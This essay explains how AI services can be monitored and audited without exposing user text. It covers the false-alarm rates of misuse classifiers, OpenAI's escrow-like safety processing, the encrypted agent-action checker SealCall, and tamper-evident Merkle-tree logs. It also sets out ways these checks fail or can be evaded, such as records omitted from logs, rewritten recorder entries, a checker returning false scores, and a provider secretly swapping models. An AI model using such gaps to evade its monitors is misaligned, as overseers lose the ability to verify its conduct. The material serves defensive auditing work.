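Banks find suspects by using software to flag unusual transfers in their own records. An employee then reviews the account, and if the transfers still seem odd, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the government. An AI service has too many conversations for its staff to read, so it relies on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as fraud or self-harm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists monitoring among the company's safeguards.

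Misuse classifiers can still work under escrow because they can read the text before the server encrypts it. After that, no employee can read the text to investigate an alarm without the trustees.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose people have a billion conversations a day with an AI service, and one in ten million is part of a plan to cause serious harm. Suppose also that the classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags one in 100,000 innocent ones, which would be very good for software that judges language.

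On an average day, 100 conversations are harmful and the classifier finds 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged conversation is harmful is

99 / (99 + 10,000) = 0.98%

If a flag alone justified opening a conversation, the trustees would open about 102 conversations for each harmful one they found, and 3.65 million innocent conversations a year. At ten minutes per request, a trustee would need about 210 full-time reviewers. The trustees would probably let software approve the requests instead, and then splitting the key would protect hardly anyone.

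A better detection rate barely changes this, since catching all 100 harmful conversations adds only one. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in ten million before a flag was as likely to be right as wrong. The result also depends on what counts as harmful:

| Share of conversations that are harmful | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
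| 1 in 10 million | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 990 | 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 50% |

A developer could make its flags look more reliable by including minor violations of its rules, so trustees should ask for the figures on the specific crime named in the order.

A second classifier might help. If it also catches 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones it receives, 98 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. This holds only if the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes. If half the false alarms come from thrillers and dark jokes that would fool any classifier, more than 5,000 false alarms remain.

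In theory, waiting for repeated flags singles out far fewer innocent users. If 50 million users each have 20 conversations a day, about 300,000 innocent users get at least one false flag in a month, but only about 900 get two or more. The real number would be higher, because a novelist who triggers one flag will probably trigger another. Waiting for repeated flags would also miss a poisoner who asks only one question.

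A flag is much more convincing when the person is already under suspicion. Suppose that, after the sister's warning about the warehouse, the police think there is a one-in-ten chance that her brother is planning a fire. A flag is 99,000 times as likely on a harmful conversation as on an innocent one, so it would change the odds from 9 to 1 against to 11,000 to 1 in favor. The odds would be lower if he writes crime fiction, which is more likely to be flagged than other innocent conversations. Trustees could therefore accept a flag as support for other evidence, but a flag alone should justify no more than saving the record from routine deletion or running another automated check.

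### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI began introducing Private Safety Processing, its system for spotting misuse across related interactions, to API customers in phases on September 22, 2026, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by a consulting company. Drawing on OpenAI's guide for customers, Convective describes how the system stores what it needs:

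1. A classifier refers an interaction for further review, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the stored record, but no copy.
4. If the automated review finds a risk, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity.

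Customers can also require their own key to decrypt a record, so OpenAI's key alone isn't enough. This is fairly close to a split key, though the second holder is the customer and not an independent trustee.

Because of the sampling rule, the stored records include some conversations that no classifier flagged. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system that looks for patterns over time has to retain some information. Gogia considers the design feasible but expects verification to be the hard part. Customers have to trust that the signal contains only what OpenAI has described.

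OpenAI promises that its staff won't receive the content of conversations, even flagged ones, but says it may use a flag's category and severity to decide whether to act against a customer. Its announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates. If most alarms are false, a category and a severity are a poor basis for suspending an account, so the customer's own security team has to check the alarms, as the bank employee does. The team can read the conversation, see, for example, that a chemist was writing a safety manual, and send OpenAI the relevant part.

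This is a reasonable arrangement for a hospital or a bank with thousands of employees. It works less well if the customer is a small company that exists to commit fraud, because the fraudsters would be investigating themselves, and individual ChatGPT users have no security team to investigate misuse.

OpenAI can also withdraw its zero-retention promise from particular customers. Under an option called Safety Retention, it may tell a customer in writing that they can no longer use certain models with zero retention, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Staff may then read the content that classifiers flag. The customer learns of the change beforehand, unlike a suspect under a secret warrant, but no outside body has to approve it.

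### Checking a request that stays encrypted

*When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for an outside company to check an AI agent's actions without seeing them. For example, an office agent may be allowed to read internal prices but instructed to send a customer only the public quotation. To judge whether the agent may send an email, a checker needs the instructions, the recipient, the content and its source. An ordinary outside checker would therefore learn any internal prices in the email, even if it blocked the message.

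Their system, SealCall, works in three steps:

1. A controller on the user's side converts the task, the proposed action and the relevant history into a list of numbers, and encrypts the list.
2. The outside company compares the encrypted list with encrypted examples of unsafe actions. It uses homomorphic encryption, so it never sees the numbers or the result.
3. The controller decrypts the similarity scores and blocks the action if the highest score exceeds a limit. If the action has changed in the meantime, the controller requests a new check.

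To compare two lists, the company multiplies them number by number and adds the results. If the action is (0.6, 0.8) and an unsafe example is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 0.6 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.96, so a limit of 0.9 would block the action. The timing tests used 16 examples and lists of 256 numbers. This calculation is small enough to run under homomorphic encryption, which is far too slow for running a large model.

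The design assumes that the outside company follows the procedure but may try to learn what it can. A company that cheated could return a false score without the controller noticing. The timing of requests also stays visible.

Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 proposed actions from public collections, 535 of them unsafe. It scored 0.840 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that were correct. It wrongly blocked 11.2% of the safe actions. CORDE's test tasks averaged 18.5 calls to outside services, so at that rate an agent would face about two wrongful blocks per task. A billion innocent requests a day would produce 112 million false alarms a day.

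The paper's comparisons with simpler methods are less encouraging than its main result. Standard logistic regression scored 0.913 on the same data and took a quarter of the time. With a target of at most 10% false alarms, a classifier given only the tool's name scored 0.846, compared with 0.812 for SealCall. Much of what SealCall detected in these tests could therefore have been detected from the metadata, which content escrow might leave readable anyway.

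The researchers also built 80 scenarios, each with four versions in which the action stayed the same and only the user's permission changed. SealCall didn't get all four versions right in any scenario. It recognizes actions that look dangerous, but it doesn't reliably determine whether Alice allowed her agent to take them.

Encryption did not change the decision in any of the 760 checks, which covered several scoring methods. One SealCall check took 0.176 seconds, about 9,000 times as long as the same comparison on unencrypted numbers. A billion checks a day would occupy about 2,000 processor cores full time and transfer roughly 460 terabytes, which a large AI company could afford. Preparing the numbers on the user's side takes another half second per request.

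SealCall suits a company that doesn't trust its own agent, but not a service that distrusts its users, because the user's side holds the key to the verdict. A user planning arson could decrypt the warning and carry on. The trustees could hold the key instead, but they would then have to take part in every request, as the ombudsman does in Jakobsson and Yung's payment system.

### Proving that nobody has removed a record

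Without opening any conversations, an auditor can learn a lot about whether the developer keeps honest logs. The basic tool is a fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long, that a hash function calculates from a file of any size. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

A developer that publishes a fingerprint today commits itself to the file and can't swap it for another tomorrow. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, write such a commitment as

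c = Hash(m ‖ r)

where m is the message, r is a random number that protects short messages from guessing, and ‖ means joining them together. In an escrow, the developer can fingerprint the encrypted record, which is already random. The auditor can then check the record without a key.

A *Merkle tree* combines many fingerprints into one. With eight records, the developer calculates eight fingerprints, joins them in pairs and fingerprints each pair, which leaves four. It repeats this to get two and then one, called the root. To prove that record 3 is in the tree, the developer hands over the encrypted record and three other fingerprints: h₄ for record 4, h₁₂ for the pair 1–2, and h₅₆₇₈ for the last four records. The auditor calculates

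h₃ = Hash(record 3)

h₃₄ = Hash(h₃ ‖ h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = Hash(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

root = Hash(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

and compares the result with the published root. Each doubling of the number of records adds only one fingerprint to the proof, so a proof for one record in a billion needs 30 fingerprints, or 960 bytes.

If the developer publishes the root and the number of records every day, the auditor can come back months later and ask for records by randomly chosen numbers. A developer that has deleted one of those records can't produce a substitute that fits the root. A sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing record if the developer has deleted one in 1,000, but only a 0.3% chance if it has deleted a single embarrassing conversation out of a million. An auditor who has a particular incident in mind should therefore ask for its records by number. Under content escrow, the auditor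 can identify them because the time and account remain readable.

### How a flight recorder for agents performed

Bindschaedler and colleagues built these checks into their recorder for AI agents. Each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it, so the entries form a chain. The recorder builds a Merkle tree for every 100 entries and publishes the root on a blockchain, along with a link to the previous root. They then attacked a log of 10,000 entries at ten different positions:

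| Attack | Caught by the chain alone | With Merkle trees | With published roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap two entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Show different people different histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone missed changes to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. It also can't expose a second history, because each version is internally consistent, so an auditor needs a root that everyone can see. There were no false alarms. These results mostly confirm that the software works as the mathematics implies. Nearly all the workloads were artificial. The researchers also replayed 38 actions by a real coding agent, but only to measure speed and storage.

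Each entry took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for a plain log. Publishing the roots for 100,000 entries would cost $2.30 on a secondary blockchain at the fees the researchers assumed, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. A chatbot service could group many more entries under each root. At the lower price, publishing one root a minute would cost about $3.30 a day, regardless of the number of conversations.

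An intruder who takes over the recorder can rewrite the entries made since the last root was published and can add false new ones. Publishing a root every minute limits the rewriting to at most one minute of existing entries, but doesn't stop the intruder from adding false ones.

Structured log entries also make an audit easier. In a simulated incident, the researchers searched for the safety rule that had evaluated a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 entries, only one of which was correct, while a search of the structured log returned only that entry.

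### The conversation that never entered the log

A Merkle tree covers only the records the developer put into it. If an engineer turns off logging on one server for an afternoon, the conversations there get no number and no fingerprint, and the day's root still matches the remaining records. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues do not aim to prove that a log is complete. Their recorder can show that a whole batch is missing, but not that an action bypassed the recorder or was suppressed before the batch closed. They suggest running the software that passes on an agent's commands in a sealed machine, so that outsiders could check that the software records everything, but they haven't built this.

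Users could help detect omitted records if the service gave each of them a signed receipt containing their record's fingerprint. If the fingerprint of Alice's record is missing from that day's tree, her receipt proves that the developer left it out. Most people would never check, though, and the arsonist would want his record to be missing.

An auditor can do the checking instead by posing as an ordinary user. If the developer leaves 1% of conversations out of the log, 300 test conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one of these. The tests must look like normal use, or the developer could log them and leave out other conversations.

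Guo and colleagues use the same trick to find out whether a service runs the model it sells. A provider could save money by substituting a cheaper model or using less precise arithmetic. It could also charge for reasoning tokens that it never generated, since customers usually can't see them. The auditor sends ordinary-looking questions and demands proof only after receiving the answers:

1. Before the service opens, the provider publishes a commitment to its full-precision model.
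2. Each time the model chooses a token, it first gives every possible token a score. The provider commits to these scores as it answers.
3. For the questions that turn out to be tests, the provider proves how far the scores were from those of the committed model, without revealing the model.
4. The auditor looks at the distances over many answers. Rounding errors produce small ones, while a different model produces much larger ones.

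EigenAI needed answers to match byte for byte, which required close control of the hardware. The system that measures distances avoids this requirement, and it reduced the number of requests the servers could handle by about 1% or less.

The number of tests depends on how often the provider cheats. In an example from the paper, the provider cheats on 10% of requests, and each test of a false answer has only a 1% chance of exposing it. To catch the provider with 95% probability, the auditor needs

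N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.1 · 0.01) ≈ 3,000

tests. That is very few for a service that answers billions of requests. But the reasoning assumes a provider that cheats for money and therefore cheats often. If it falsified one answer in a million, the auditor would need about 300 million tests.

The method gives an auditor good grounds to trust the model version and token counts in the log as a whole, but it is little help to a family that wants to know whether the developer altered one conversation with a relative who died.

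### Counting without reading

Auditors and researchers also want totals, such as how many conversations a classifier flagged for fraud in October. The trustees can use the ElGamal encryption from the earlier examples to supply these totals without decrypting individual records. The private key is again 7, the public key is 13, and every calculation keeps the remainder after division by 23.

The server attaches an encrypted 2 to each flagged conversation and an encrypted 1 to every other. Suppose three records carry the pairs (16, 13), (8, 12) and (9, 8), and all arithmetic is modulo 23. Multiplying the first numbers gives 2, and multiplying the second numbers gives 6. The trustees decrypt only the combined pair (2, 6). The mask is 2⁷, which is 13, and 6 divided by 13 is 4, because 13 · 4 = 52, which is 6 modulo 23. Since 4 is 2², two of the three conversations were flagged, and nobody has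 learned which.

The trustees have to refuse totals for very small groups, because the total for one conversation is that conversation's flag. They also have to watch for pairs of requests. If an auditor gets the totals with and without Alice's records, the difference is the total for her records alone.

*Differential privacy* deals with this by adding random noise to each total. With a common type of noise at a fairly strict setting, the published figure is within 30 of the true one 95% of the time, and adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any particular result by at most about 10%. An error of 30 hardly matters in a total of 12,400, but it would make a count of five bioweapon requests useless, and that is the kind of figure a safety auditor would most want.

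Someone has to choose the categories before flags can be counted. Anthropic's Clio, described in December 2024, was an early attempt to find categories in the conversations themselves. A model summarized each conversation without private details, software grouped similar summaries, and a model described each group. Clio hid groups that were too small, so analysts saw descriptions of common uses instead of individual chats. It relied on the models to leave out private details, and testing can provide evidence that they do but can't guarantee it. *Urania* (2025), a design by researchers at Google, added differential privacy to the grouping and the descriptions.

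Both approaches need readable text at some point. In an escrow, the developer would have to produce the summaries, preferably inside a sealed machine, before locking the conversations, and then delete the readable copies.

### What outside auditors could ask for

The White House said on December 3, 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September.

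It is unclear what access to usage logs, if any, these auditors will have. Being hired doesn't by itself entitle an auditor to see particular records, so much will depend on the contracts and the standards. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its written safety procedures may never ask for a log.

Auditors who look at logs could do most of their work with daily roots, record counts, encrypted samples and test conversations, none of which exposes a user's text. They would still need to open some conversations, for example to check whether a classifier's flags are usually right. Reading 400 flagged conversations chosen at random would measure the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points, and the trustees could approve that as a single request with the account names removed.

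The roots are the most urgent contract term because a developer can't supply them convincingly later. If an auditor starts work in January but receives the first root in March, the developer could have removed any January or February record before calculating the root.
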